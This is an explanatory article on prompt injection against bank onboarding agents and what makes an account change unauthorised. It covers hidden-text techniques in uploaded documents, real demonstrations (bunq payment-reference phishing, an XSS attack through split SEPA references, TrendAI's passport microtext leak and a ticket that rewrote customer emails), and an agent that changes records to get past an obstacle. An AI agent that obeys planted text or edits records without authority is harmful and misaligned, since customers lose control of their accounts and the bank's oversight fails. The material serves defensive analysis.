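# Prompt injection and unauthorised account changes by a bank's customer-onboarding AI agent

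## What a customer-onboarding agent does and which records it can change

A customer-onboarding agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take a bank's new customers through application, identity checks and account opening. Banks have long automated parts of this work with fixed rules, but in an onboarding agent a language model reads the documents and chooses the next step. The documents come from strangers, who can plant text in them that the model follows as an instruction. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. If the agent can also edit customer records, planted text can lead it to change the record of someone who never asked for a change. The potential harm depends first on the agent's job and on what the bank lets it change.

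### One application, from form to open account

Onboarding starts when the applicant fills in a form with their name, date of birth, address, email address and phone number. They also upload documents, usually a passport or driving licence and a proof of address such as a utility bill.

The bank then has to establish who the applicant is and what risk they pose. The law requires these checks, which the industry calls KYC ("know your customer"). Staff or software compare the form with the documents and look for signs of tampering. They search for the name on sanctions lists, which record people and firms the law forbids the bank to deal with, and on lists of politically exposed persons, meaning holders of public office and those close to them. If the applicant is a company, the bank also traces its owners. The bank uses the results to assign a risk rating, often just low, medium or high. The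 rating determines how much more evidence the bank asks for now and how closely it watches the account afterwards. If the bank finds no reason to refuse, it opens the account and fills in the customer record with contact details, limits and anyone else who may use the account.

Onboarding also involves correcting records. People mistype their phone numbers or move house before the card arrives, and some applicants turn out to be existing customers with an old savings account and an outdated address. The onboarding process therefore has to search existing records and sometimes amend them, as well as create new ones. This is how an onboarding agent can end up with the power to edit the record of someone who has been with the bank for a decade.

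Fixed rules handle most files, but not all. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, argues in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that at a large bank even 1% of cases outside the rules means thousands of exceptions, such as an identity card about to expire. Goldman's agents, which run on Anthropic's Claude model, make what Argenti calls "micro decisions within boundaries". They review documents, identify the people and companies in them, and work out whether the bank should ask for another document. They also detect when a spouse co-owns a company and so needs a separate KYC check.

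### Model, instructions, tools, memory

A customer-onboarding agent has four parts. The language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The bank writes the instructions, which describe the job and its rules. The tools are ordinary software that the model can call. The memory holds what has happened so far in the case, and in some systems it also keeps notes from one case to the next.

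These parts run in a loop. The surrounding software combines the instructions, a description of each tool, the memory and whatever the agent has just read into one long text. The model then outputs either a message or a tool call, which is a request for other software to do something, such as read a file or update a record. A tool call has a fixed form that names the tool and gives the details, such as the customer number, the field to change and the new value. The model does not access any database directly. Ordinary software receives the call, carries it out or refuses it, and adds the result to the text for the next round. One application may need a dozen rounds. Prompt injection exploits the fact that the words on a utility bill reach the model in the same text as the bank's own instructions.

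A read tool fetches information without changing it, while a write tool changes stored data. If an agent misuses a read tool, it may mishandle the current case or expose information it should not have fetched, and both can be serious. The effects of a bad write last longer because the new value stays in the record, and the next employee or program to read it has no particular reason to doubt it.

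A tool call is only a request until the core banking system accepts the write. *The Agent Is the Easy Part*, by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), warns against agents that tell a customer something is settled before then. Its rule is "No system receipt means no confirmed action." BCG is concerned with the customer's trust, but the gap between the request and the saved record also matters for security, because a bank can put a check there.

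Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in American Banker that Claude "is not acting as the system of record". He places it in the workflow layer, with the accounting and compliance platforms remaining authoritative. That is a fair description of a system that only extracts and compares information. This separation offers less protection once the agent has a write tool, because the tool lets the agent's output enter the authoritative record.

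### Onboarder, a design that ends in a report

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), includes a case study of an automated client-onboarding system called Onboarder. CSA released the document on 17 June 2026, after a public consultation, as an addendum to its 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems. It shows system owners how to map an agent's workflow and look for places where an attacker could exploit it.

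Onboarder splits the work among several agents, one of which directs the others. One agent fetches the applicant's documents, another evaluates them, and another writes the report. The agents pass material to each other through a shared memory. The finished report goes to a human evaluator.

The shared memory is convenient, but it also lets errors spread between agents. If the document-fetching agent stores a doctored sentence from a bank statement, the evaluation agent may rely on it and the report-writing agent may report it as a finding. CSA rates the risk of the design's weak points. Still, the chain ends with a person. As long as no agent in the chain has a write tool for customer records, planted text can change a record only by first misleading the evaluator, and it cannot change an unrelated customer's phone number. The obvious harm is that the bank accepts an applicant it should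 have rejected.

If the agents have a write tool, they can change a database within seconds of reaching a conclusion about a file, without waiting for a person to review it. A person sees the change later or never.

### An invented bank

The running example is an invention, figures included. A bank's onboarding agent handles 2,000 applications a day, which is one every 43 seconds around the clock. It has six tools:

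- *Read document* returns the text of a file that an applicant has uploaded.
- *Search customer* looks for existing records by name, date of birth or customer number.
- *Create application* opens a case and, when the checks are complete, the account.
- *Update customer* replaces the value of one field in one customer's record.
- *Set risk rating* stores the outcome of the KYC checks.
- *Send message* emails or texts an applicant or customer.

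*Read document* and *search customer* are read tools. *Create application*, *update customer* and *set risk rating* are write tools. *Send message* does not change customer records, but the bank cannot recall a message after it is sent.

In a typical case, the agent reads an applicant's passport and utility bill, finds no existing record, creates the application, sets the rating to low and sends a welcome message. For another applicant, the search might find a savings account from 2015 with a phone number that no longer matches the form. The agent then calls *update customer* to replace the number. The bank provided the tool for cases like this and kept its design simple, so it accepts any customer number and doesn't check that the record belongs to the person whose application is open.

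Then an applicant uploads a proof of address containing a hidden instruction to replace the email address and phone number of someone else, an existing customer who hasn't applied for anything. If the model follows it, the resulting tool calls look just like the savings customer's correction, with the same tool and fields but another person's customer number.

### What each field is worth to an outsider

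Banks use a customer's email address and phone number to decide whether they are dealing with that customer. Password-reset links go to the email address, and one-time codes to confirm payments often go to the phone. Someone who controls both can often pass for the customer, and changing the contact details is a common first step in account takeover, in which an outsider gains control of a customer's account. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* attributes 71% of fraud incidents and losses to unauthorised-party fraud, in which someone other than the customer gets into the account, and lists credential theft and account takeover as its main drivers.

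| Field in the record | What the bank uses it for | What control of it gives an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | Password resets, statements, security alerts | Reset links arrive in the outsider's inbox, and warnings stop reaching the customer |
| Phone number | One-time codes, call-backs to confirm a request | The outsider receives the codes and answers the call-back |
| Postal address | Replacement cards, PINs, letters | A new card or PIN goes to an address of the outsider's choosing |
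| Authorised users | Access for a second person | The outsider can use the account under their own name, with no need to pose as the customer |
| Risk rating | Depth of checks, closeness of monitoring | A low rating on the outsider's own account brings fewer questions about the money passing through it |
| Limits | Caps on payments, withdrawals or credit | More money can leave before a cap stops it |

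Changing some of these fields alone gains an attacker little. A higher payment limit is of no use to an outsider who cannot log in. If an attacker changes only the phone number or only the email address, the bank can still send a warning to the other, which is why the hidden instruction in the example replaces both.

### How much write access banks have given

No survey from 2026 seems to count the banks whose agents can write to customer records during onboarding. The available figures cover agents in general and use terms such as "experimenting" and "piloting", which could describe almost any level of use. According to Retail Banker International, 52% of the firms covered worldwide by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) were experimenting with agentic AI. A June survey by the accounting firm KPMG, reported in PYMNTS's *51%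 of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), found that 51% of banks were piloting agents. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise taking claims of adoption "with a pinch of salt" because the industry has neither a clear definition nor a way to measure the financial return.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked UK financial firms how much their AI agents may do without a person. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) draws on answers from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the detailed section on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, and the same share used them to support human decisions. Agents that execute actions within preset rules were present at 46% of the firms,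 and agents that need human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

An agent that updates customer records under preset rules would count towards the 46%, but that figure is far too broad to serve as an estimate for onboarding. It includes firms whose agents act anywhere in the business, and the most common agents in the survey were for office productivity and coding. Firms were more cautious with sensitive tasks, such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. No more than 9% used agents for any one of these tasks or planned to within a year. Correcting a phone number is neither a payment nor an approval, however, so a bank whose agent approves no customers could still let it edit their contact details.

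Most accounts of particular onboarding projects describe a person at the end of the process, much as in Onboarder. Reuters' *Goldman Sachs teams up with Anthropic to automate banking tasks* (2026) reports that Goldman confirmed in February that it was building agents for client due diligence and onboarding, after six months of work with Anthropic engineers inside its own teams. American Banker reports that Goldman keeps a human in the loop. Incore Bank ran a trial of agent-based KYC, and the companies involved said that human oversight continued throughout, according to The Paypers. In the design in BCG's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026), the agent weighs identity, sanctions, fraud and credit data and writes a risk summary, and the bank decides only after a human has reviewed the summary. Greg Ruppert of FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes agents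 as moving "from conceptual discussion into early practical deployment". Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* also lists agents acting beyond their intended scope and authority among the risks.

Other plans leave less time for human review. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that JP Morgan was preparing an "agentic-first" onboarding system to cut a process that takes up to five days to less than a minute. The article describes a plan and does not establish that the system went live on schedule. If a case does close in under a minute, a person is unlikely to have read the file first.

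Backbase's *AI in banking*, a marketing page from a banking software vendor, describes an agent that takes the customer's ID and proof of address, extracts the data, checks it against official registries and "writes results back", with no human reviewer in standard cases. The agent writes to a shared data layer in Backbase's product. Whether the changes also reach the bank's core customer record depends on how each bank connects the two.

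## Prompt injection and how it enters an onboarding file

Strictly defined, prompt injection is text from someone without authority over the agent that the model follows as if it were an instruction. At the invented bank, only the bank has that authority, which it exercises by writing the agent's instructions. Applicants may supply facts and make requests, which the agent handles under the bank's rules, but they may not direct its work. It is prompt injection if the model finds an order on a utility bill to replace another customer's phone number and carries it out. If the model ignores the order, the attempt has failed, although security writers often use the same term for attempts.

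In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the conversation with the model, as when an applicant tells an onboarding chatbot to skip the sanctions search. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in material that the agent reads while working, such as a document or an email, and so doesn't need access to the agent itself. The hidden instruction in the proof of address is indirect because it arrives inside a file.

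OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection more narrowly, as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading the model. That definition suits a personal assistant, which works for its user. In onboarding, the closest thing to a user is the applicant, who is also the most likely attacker, so a definition based on authority fits better.

### One stream of text

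A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. It receives the bank's instructions and the text of the utility bill in the same sequence. The surrounding software separates the parts with markers, usually called role tags, that show whether each part came from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Developers train models to rank developer instructions above a user's message and to treat a tool's output only as information. But a tag is only more input to the prediction, so it makes some outputs more likely and cannot block any. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

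Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how a model tells the sources apart. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to predict the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tags differed, the classifiers could learn only the tags' effect. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifiers gave the reasoning text an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as coming from the user. The model's internal activity reflected how the text sounded, and the false tag made almost no difference.

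Style also affected what models did. Ye and colleagues attacked several models with forged text that resembled the models' own reasoning, then had another model rephrase the forgeries to remove that style while keeping the argument. The attacks' success rate fell from 61% to 10%. For a bank, this suggests that the agent may give more weight to a sentence on a utility bill if it reads like one of the bank's own case notes. The gardening test used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to the models banks use.

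Better training might narrow the problem, but there is a mathematical argument that it cannot guarantee a cure. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model converts each token into numbers in the same way whoever wrote it. The word "update" begins as the same numbers in the bank's instructions and on the bill. Suppose an ideal guesser sees a piece of the model's internal representation and has to decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with each equally likely. The lowest error rate it can reach is

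½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same spread of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the ideal guesser is still wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that chooses the tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the unlimited ways of writing the same thing. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that a mere change of encoding, such as swapping letters for lookalikes, never alters a tool call.

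The proof does not establish how often attacks work. It also assumes, rather than derives, the overlap for representations deep inside a model. The property in question is weaker than a bank would want because it allows tool calls to depend on what untrusted text means, so a model could satisfy it perfectly and still follow a plainly worded order on a utility bill. The paper's list of exceptions is more practical. The result does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or those in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

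### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of SQL into a field meant for other data, such as a surname. If the program pastes the fragment into its own query without checking it, the database runs the attacker's addition along with the rest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places both in a family of attacks that exploit a channel carrying both data and commands. The family also includes buffer overflows, in which data overruns into the memory that controls a program.

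Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program first sends the database a query with a gap for a value, such as a surname. The database works out the query's structure before it receives the surname, so it can treat the surname only as a value. This works because SQL's grammar lets software tell exactly where the command ends and the value begins. Narisetty and colleagues point out that ordinary language has no grammar that separates orders from information. For example, "Replace the phone number" is the same sentence whether it appears in the bank's instructions or on an applicant's bill.

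David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous" because developers who know SQL injection may expect an equivalent fix, and there may never be one. The article recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with legitimate powers that someone without those powers can exploit.

Using parameterised queries everywhere would not protect the invented bank from its attacker, because the attack happens before the query, when the bill influences which call the model makes. The model calls *update customer* with a real customer number, a real field and a properly formed phone number. The tool passes these to the database in a parameterised query, and the database correctly stores the phone number as data.

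### Jailbreaks, fooled clerks, forgeries and bad memories

Jailbreaking is an attempt to get past a model's built-in safety filters, for example to make it explain how to build a weapon. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, has long objected to people confusing the two. Willison (2024) explains the difference, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the definitions. Willison calls an attack prompt injection only if it joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted instructions, whereas a person alone with a model can attempt a jailbreak. The distinction matters to a bank because a model that refuses every dangerous question may still change a phone number for the wrong person, since the request is harmless in itself and the agent handles it routinely.

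Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the developer's instructions, to get around a policy.

OpenAI describes prompt injection as a type of social engineering and compares it to phishing. Both attacks can rely on false claims of urgency or authority. A clerk knows that an electricity bill is not a source of instructions for bank staff, so a fraudster would do better to telephone the clerk and pose as head office. But a model may follow instructions written in the bill itself. The fraudster can also reuse wording that worked, because the next file goes to the same model.

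A forged document contains false information. If an applicant edits the address on a bill and the agent believes it, the agent is still doing its job, but with bad evidence. An injected document contains text that changes the agent's task. Simonchik (2026), in *The New KYC Threat Model*, distinguishes forged documents from "weaponized" ones and notes that a file can be both. *Infinite Loop#31*, a newsletter from the lending-software company FinBox, points out that a genuine file can also carry a command. For example, banks print payment references written by other people on their statements, and checks for tampering would not detect a command in one of them.

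Poisoned memory is harder to classify. An attacker may get text into the notes that an agent keeps between cases. A false fact misinforms the agent, but an instruction that the agent follows in a later case is a delayed indirect prompt injection, and the application that delivered it may have closed weeks before. Poisoned training data is different because it alters the model before the bank gives it a file to read, so the bank would have to retrain or replace the model rather than delete a note. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, nevertheless classes poisoned training data as "supply-chain" prompt injection, together with text planted in the stores from which an agent retrieves information.

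### "Please treat as urgent"

Suppose an applicant writes "please treat as urgent" in the form's comments field. Applicants may ask for that. If the bank has told the agent to move urgent cases up the queue, the agent is following the bank's instructions when it does so. But if the agent skips the sanctions search to save time, it has let the comment override the bank's procedure. This is prompt injection even though the applicant meant no harm, because the definition depends on who had authority and what the model did.

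Grammar is also a poor guide, because injected text need not be phrased as an order. A line on a bill might state that another customer's record is out of date and give a "correct" phone number. An agent with instructions to fix outdated records could act on it. A better test is whether the text supplied a value for a step the bank had prescribed or caused a new step. Applicants who give their own new number on the form are supplying a value. A line about a stranger's record causes a new step, because no sensible procedure uses one person's electricity bill to correct another person's details. The test is less decisive if the bank told its agent to correct any outdated details it comes across. The agent is then arguably doing what the bank asked, and much of the fault lies in the instruction.

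The agent could not do its job under a simple rule against acting on anything it reads. Wang and colleagues criticise existing tests of defences for largely leaving out tasks in which an agent has to choose its next action based on what it finds along the way. Onboarding includes many such tasks. For example, when a company registry shows that a firm has changed its name, the agent should search the sanctions lists again under the new name.

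Some attacks on agents do not depend on the model following a planted instruction. In August, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's correction that an attack on a coding agent had exploited the agent's surroundings instead. An onboarding agent could be attacked the same way, for instance through a flaw in the software that opens PDFs, and the bank would then have an ordinary security hole to fix.

### Where outsiders can write

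An applicant controls every part of the proof of address, and the agent has to read it, so it is a convenient place to hide an instruction. Software that extracts text from a PDF returns white letters on a white page as well as black ones. *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (Schneier, 2025) describes an attack by the security researcher Michael Bargury that relied on this. Bargury put a 300-word instruction for ChatGPT, in white text in a size-one font, into what looked like a document on company meeting policies. A person scrolling through would be unlikely to notice it.

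Photographs and scans can hide text too. According to Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, models that accept images, such as GPT-4o, can extract text from pictures that look blank to people. In free-text fields and emails, an attacker can use characters that take up no visible space. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes this technique in its survey of attacks on financial AI.

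The person who submits a file may not know what is in it. Turrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack Buried in a Bank Tokenized Deposits Report* describes transparent text on the cover and ninth page of a published finance report, telling AI systems how to summarise it. Turrin says the report's author, RWA.io, was not to blame and was apparently just as surprised. Someone applying for a business account could likewise upload an invoice or a set of accounts that another person had prepared, containing text the applicant had never seen.

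Other text comes from people with no part in the application. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) lists payment references, merchant details, support messages and customer-service notes among the fields that a bank's assistant may retrieve. Few banks designed these fields for a reader that might act on them. The table assumes an agent that handles standard cases alone and passes unusual ones to staff.

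| Entry point | Who can write there | Whether a person at the bank normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded PDFs and images | The applicant, and anyone who prepared or edited the file | Staff see the visible page if they open the file, but not the hidden text |
| Free-text form fields | Anyone who starts an application | Only if the case goes to a reviewer |
| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Often not, if the agent reads the mailbox first |
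| Company registries | The company's officers, or an agent who files for them | Rarely, because the agent fetches the entry itself |
| Payment references | Anyone who sends money to the account | Rarely; the account holder sees them on a statement |
| Retrieved past cases | Staff and other agents, who may copy in an applicant's words | Someone may have seen the case when it was open, but seldom looks again |

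Past cases need particular care because they can contain text whose source is no longer recorded. If an agent copies a sentence from a utility bill into a case summary, the next agent to retrieve the summary finds the sentence among the bank's own notes.

### Payment references at two banks

Payment references are a small part of an onboarding file. An agent may read them on an applicant's bank statement or in an existing customer's transaction history. But they have featured in two of the clearest demonstrations of prompt injection at banks, perhaps because almost anyone can write one by sending a payment.

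Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security company that tested the AI assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant answers customers' questions. In the test, the attacker sent the target €0.02 and wrote an instruction in the description field. The instruction had no effect until the customer asked the assistant for something routine, such as a list of recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the transaction records, and the model received the attacker's description along with the others. The model followed the instruction and showed the customer a phishing message that posed as a request from the bank to confirm their identity again. The message appeared in the bank's own app and could mention real transactions because the assistant had access to the account.

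Bunq already had guardrails, or filters for malicious text, but they missed this description because it resembled ordinary transaction data. Bunq then changed the assistant and confirmed with Blue41 that the fix worked. The attack only put a message on a screen, which the customer would still have had to fall for, and the assistant altered no customer record.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes an attack that reached further into the bank's systems. The security firm was trying out the assistant of its own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could look up customer data and take actions such as adding a payee. The researchers found that if a payee's name contained web-page code, the assistant could repeat the name in its reply and the customer's browser would run the code, a long-familiar flaw called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Their test code ran inside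 the customer's logged-in session, fetched the customer's email address from the bank and sent it to an outside server. An attacker could have requested much more. The researchers thought the only barrier left between the attacker and the money was multi-factor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone.

So far the researchers had attacked only their own session. To attack someone else's, they had to get the code to that person's assistant. One way was to put the code in white text on an invoice, along with a request to repeat the payee's strange name in full. The code ran if a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee.

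The other route was the payment reference. In SEPA, the system for euro transfers, references are limited to 140 characters and cannot include the angle brackets that web code needs. The researchers split their text between two one-cent transfers, wrote the forbidden characters in a substitute notation and asked the model to reassemble the text. The references would almost certainly have been harmless on a conventional web page, but the model decoded them and so undid the bank's restriction on characters.

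The evidence for this second route is weaker. The researchers tested a live banking system with their company's real account, so they were wary of sending too many test transfers. In their video, the customer's request also repeats some of the instructions. They reported the flaw on 13 July 2026, and the bank acknowledged it two days later and fixed it that afternoon. The attack took over a customer's session but did not involve an onboarding agent, and the test code only read data.

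### A passport that gave instructions

The closest documented case to the invented bank's comes from a laboratory. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, published in July 2026, describes a passport-checking system that researchers built with the usual stages of a KYC process. The applicant uploads an image of a passport, and software converts it to text. An agent running on Claude Code extracts the name, date of birth and other details and saves them to a database. A web page then shows the applicant the saved details to confirm.

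The researchers hid text in a passport image. Biometric Update's *KYC in the age of LLMs* describes it as microtext worked into the visual design of the document. The text was written to look like an internal audit note about an incomplete record and did not name any tool. The agent worked out which tools to call, read other customers' passport details and saved them in the issuing-authority field of the attacker's own record. The confirmation page then displayed them to the attacker. The researchers then tried 200 such texts on 13 models, and most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some data.

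Simonchik stresses that this was a research demonstration, not a publicly described breach at a bank. It also differs from the running example in that the agent read other people's records but changed only the attacker's. The agent could have changed the others too, because the researchers had given it read and write access to the whole database, while an applicant could only upload a document and view their own details.

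In a separate test, TrendAI got an agent to change other customers' details, but through a support ticket rather than a KYC document. The agent was meant to read new tickets and set their priority. Text in one ticket led it to replace the email address of every customer in the test database with encrypted text, and it then set the ticket's priority as usual. No public report seems to describe a KYC document causing an agent to change an unrelated customer's contact details.

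There is even less evidence of prompt injection in loan documents. FinBox gives a hypothetical example in which a borrower hides an instruction in a genuine bank statement for the lender's agent to mark the KYC checks as passed and pay out the loan.

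## What makes an account change unauthorised

When the invented bank's agent follows the hidden instruction and replaces a stranger's email address, the change is unauthorised because nobody with a right to decide about that record requested or approved it. None of the bank's systems malfunctions. The agent signs in to the customer database with its own valid credentials. The database confirms that the agent may use *update customer* and saves the new address, and the log records a permitted action by a known user.

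### A valid login and a permitted tool

People use "authorised" to mean several different things. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Technical permission is what the software allows the requester to do. An instruction is the text that led the agent to act, whether the bank wrote it or a stranger put it on a bill. Authority is a person's or role's right to have a particular change made to a particular record. Customers have authority over their own contact details, while the bank has authority over the risk rating, which it exercises through its KYC procedure.

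Software can easily check authentication and permission against a credential and a list of allowed tools that the bank has stored in advance. Authority is harder to check because it depends on who wants the particular change, and a tool call does not include that information.

An unauthorised account change is a saved change to a customer record that no one with authority over that record requested or approved. Attempts that the database refuses do not count.

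Giving the agent a tool that accepts any customer number does not mean the bank has approved every change the agent can make with it, just as giving a cleaner a master key does not permit the cleaner to read the files in every office. A technical permission is usually wider than the approval behind it, because it is simpler to give a program access to every record than to describe each change it should make. The bank can still approve changes in general terms. If its procedure is to replace an old phone number whenever an applicant proves to be an existing customer and gives a new one, it has approved thousands of changes that no employee will ever look at.

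The objection is stronger if the bank told its agent to correct any outdated details it finds, but changing the customer's email address to a stranger's is still unauthorised. The bank has no right to redirect a customer's mail to an outsider, so a careless instruction from the bank cannot give the agent that right. Whether something is prompt injection depends on who has authority over the agent, while whether a change is unauthorised depends on who has authority over the record.

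### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Programs with more permissions than their users caused this kind of trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write to the system directory that held the statistics file.

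The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing information because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but users sometimes had good reason to send output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to amend the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. The compiler's code was correct until Tymshare widened the compiler's permission. A bank could create the same problem by building an update tool for trained staff, who check a caller's identity before they use it, and then connecting that tool to an agent.

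Hardy writes that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user to write the user's output and from Tymshare to write the statistics, but no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. The onboarding agent is in the same position. An applicant gives it authority over the applicant's own details, while the bank gives it the power to write to any record. When it changes the stranger's email address, it uses the bank's power to do what the writer of the text on the bill wants. The customer number plays the same role as the file name. Anyone who learns the number can write it down, and knowing it doesn't show that they have a right to the record.

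Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program state which authority it was using. Some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen logical operators. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. At a bank, the equivalent would be to give the agent a reference to the applicant's own record instead of a tool that accepts any record's number.

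That would protect the stranger, but an agent could still misuse its power over the applicant's record. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of a program free from confused deputy attacks. They related it to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted data cannot influence trusted data. An onboarding agent cannot fully meet that standard, because its job is to let a stranger's documents influence the bank's records in approved ways.

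The compiler's user put the file name in a field meant for file names, but a utility bill has no field for requests to the bank. The agent therefore makes an additional error that the compiler did not, mistaking a piece of evidence for a request before using the bank's power to carry it out.

### Clark and Wilson's bookkeeping rules

Much of early computer security concerned keeping secrets. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* that businesses needed a different kind of security. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting held that October to discuss the paper, summarises their complaint that research had served the military's interest in confidentiality at the expense of the integrity commercial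 users required. Companies care who reads their accounts, but they care more that the accounts are correct. The people best placed to falsify them are often employees who already have the permissions to do so.

Clark and Wilson took their remedies from bookkeeping. In a well-formed transaction, a user can change important data only through a procedure that keeps the data correct. The classic example is double-entry bookkeeping. A clerk who records a payment out of the cash account must make a matching entry elsewhere, so altering one figure unbalances the books. Clark and Wilson call the important data "constrained" and anything that arrives from outside "unconstrained". A procedure that accepts outside input must turn any such input into a valid change or reject it. Each permission names a user, a procedure and the data on which that user may run it.

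At the invented bank, customer records are constrained data and an applicant's utility bill is unconstrained data. Nobody could certify the language model as a procedure in Clark and Wilson's sense, because that would require knowing what it will do with every possible bill. *Update customer* is ordinary code, so somebody could certify it, but its present form would fail. Although it might check that a phone number has the right number of digits, it does not check whether the number came from the person whose record it will change.

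Clark and Wilson use the term external consistency for the match between data and the world. The attacker's phone number is valid, but it isn't the customer's, so the record is now false. The bank's three-part permission consists of the agent, *update customer* and every customer the bank has. Because it covers every customer, it satisfies the form of the rule but loses most of the protection the rule is meant to provide.

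The model's other main principle is separation of duty, which divides a transaction among several people so that none of them can commit fraud alone. In a purchasing department, one employee places the order, another records the delivery, and a third pays the invoice only if the order and the delivery record match. Banks call a version of this maker-checker, the rule that whoever proposes a change may not approve it. The onboarding agent is both maker and checker, because it reads the bill, decides that a record needs correcting and saves the correction.

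Adding another agent as a checker would not necessarily restore the separation of duties. That separation works on people because they would have to conspire to get around it, which is risky. Two copies of the same model can both follow the same injected instruction in a bill without conspiring.

### Five changes, with and without an attacker

| Change | Who asked for it | Who has authority over it | Result |
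|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant corrects their own address | The applicant | The applicant | Authorised |
| Text in an applicant's document replaces another customer's email address | Whoever wrote the text | The other customer | Unauthorised |
| Text in an applicant's document lowers the applicant's risk rating | Whoever wrote the text | The bank | Unauthorised |
| A customer's personal AI agent logs in with the customer's password and changes the phone number | The customer, or nobody | The customer | Depends on whether the customer asked |
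| The bank's agent changes a record to get past an obstacle, with no attacker | Nobody | The customer or the bank, depending on the field | Unauthorised |

An applicant's own correction is clearly authorised if the applicant is who they claim to be and the agent saves what they wrote. If the agent misreads house number 14 as 41, the definition counts the change as unauthorised because nobody asked for 41, though most banks would call it a data-entry error. The definition is arguably too broad here, but the customer's new card would still go to the wrong house, and the bank would have to find and reverse the change whatever it called it.

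The change to another customer's email address would be unauthorised even if the planted text were true. A well-meaning relative might write the customer's real new address on a document, and the customer might approve the change afterwards. Until then, the bank has changed the record at the request of someone with no right to decide. Some people do have authority over another person's account, for example under a power of attorney, but banks have procedures for establishing that authority, and these do not include accepting a sentence written on an electricity bill.

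Authority can differ between fields in the same record. The applicant may change the address but not the risk rating. A check that the agent is editing the right person's record would pass here, because the customer number is correct and the agent has to set some rating anyway. The victim is the bank, which will now monitor the account less closely than it intended.

A forged payslip could produce the same low rating, but the bank's approval would cover that change because it covers any rating reached by the bank's procedure, including mistaken ones. A rating produced by planted text is unauthorised because it did not come from that procedure. Both records would show the same word in the same field, so an investigator would need the original document to tell the cases apart.

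### Passwords lent to software

Mills reported in *Scoop* (Axios, October 2026) that major US banks were detecting unauthorised third-party AI agents inside customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the access broke the rules even though the customer had agreed to it. Mills said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* that many cases involved agents the bank had not yet had a chance to vet.

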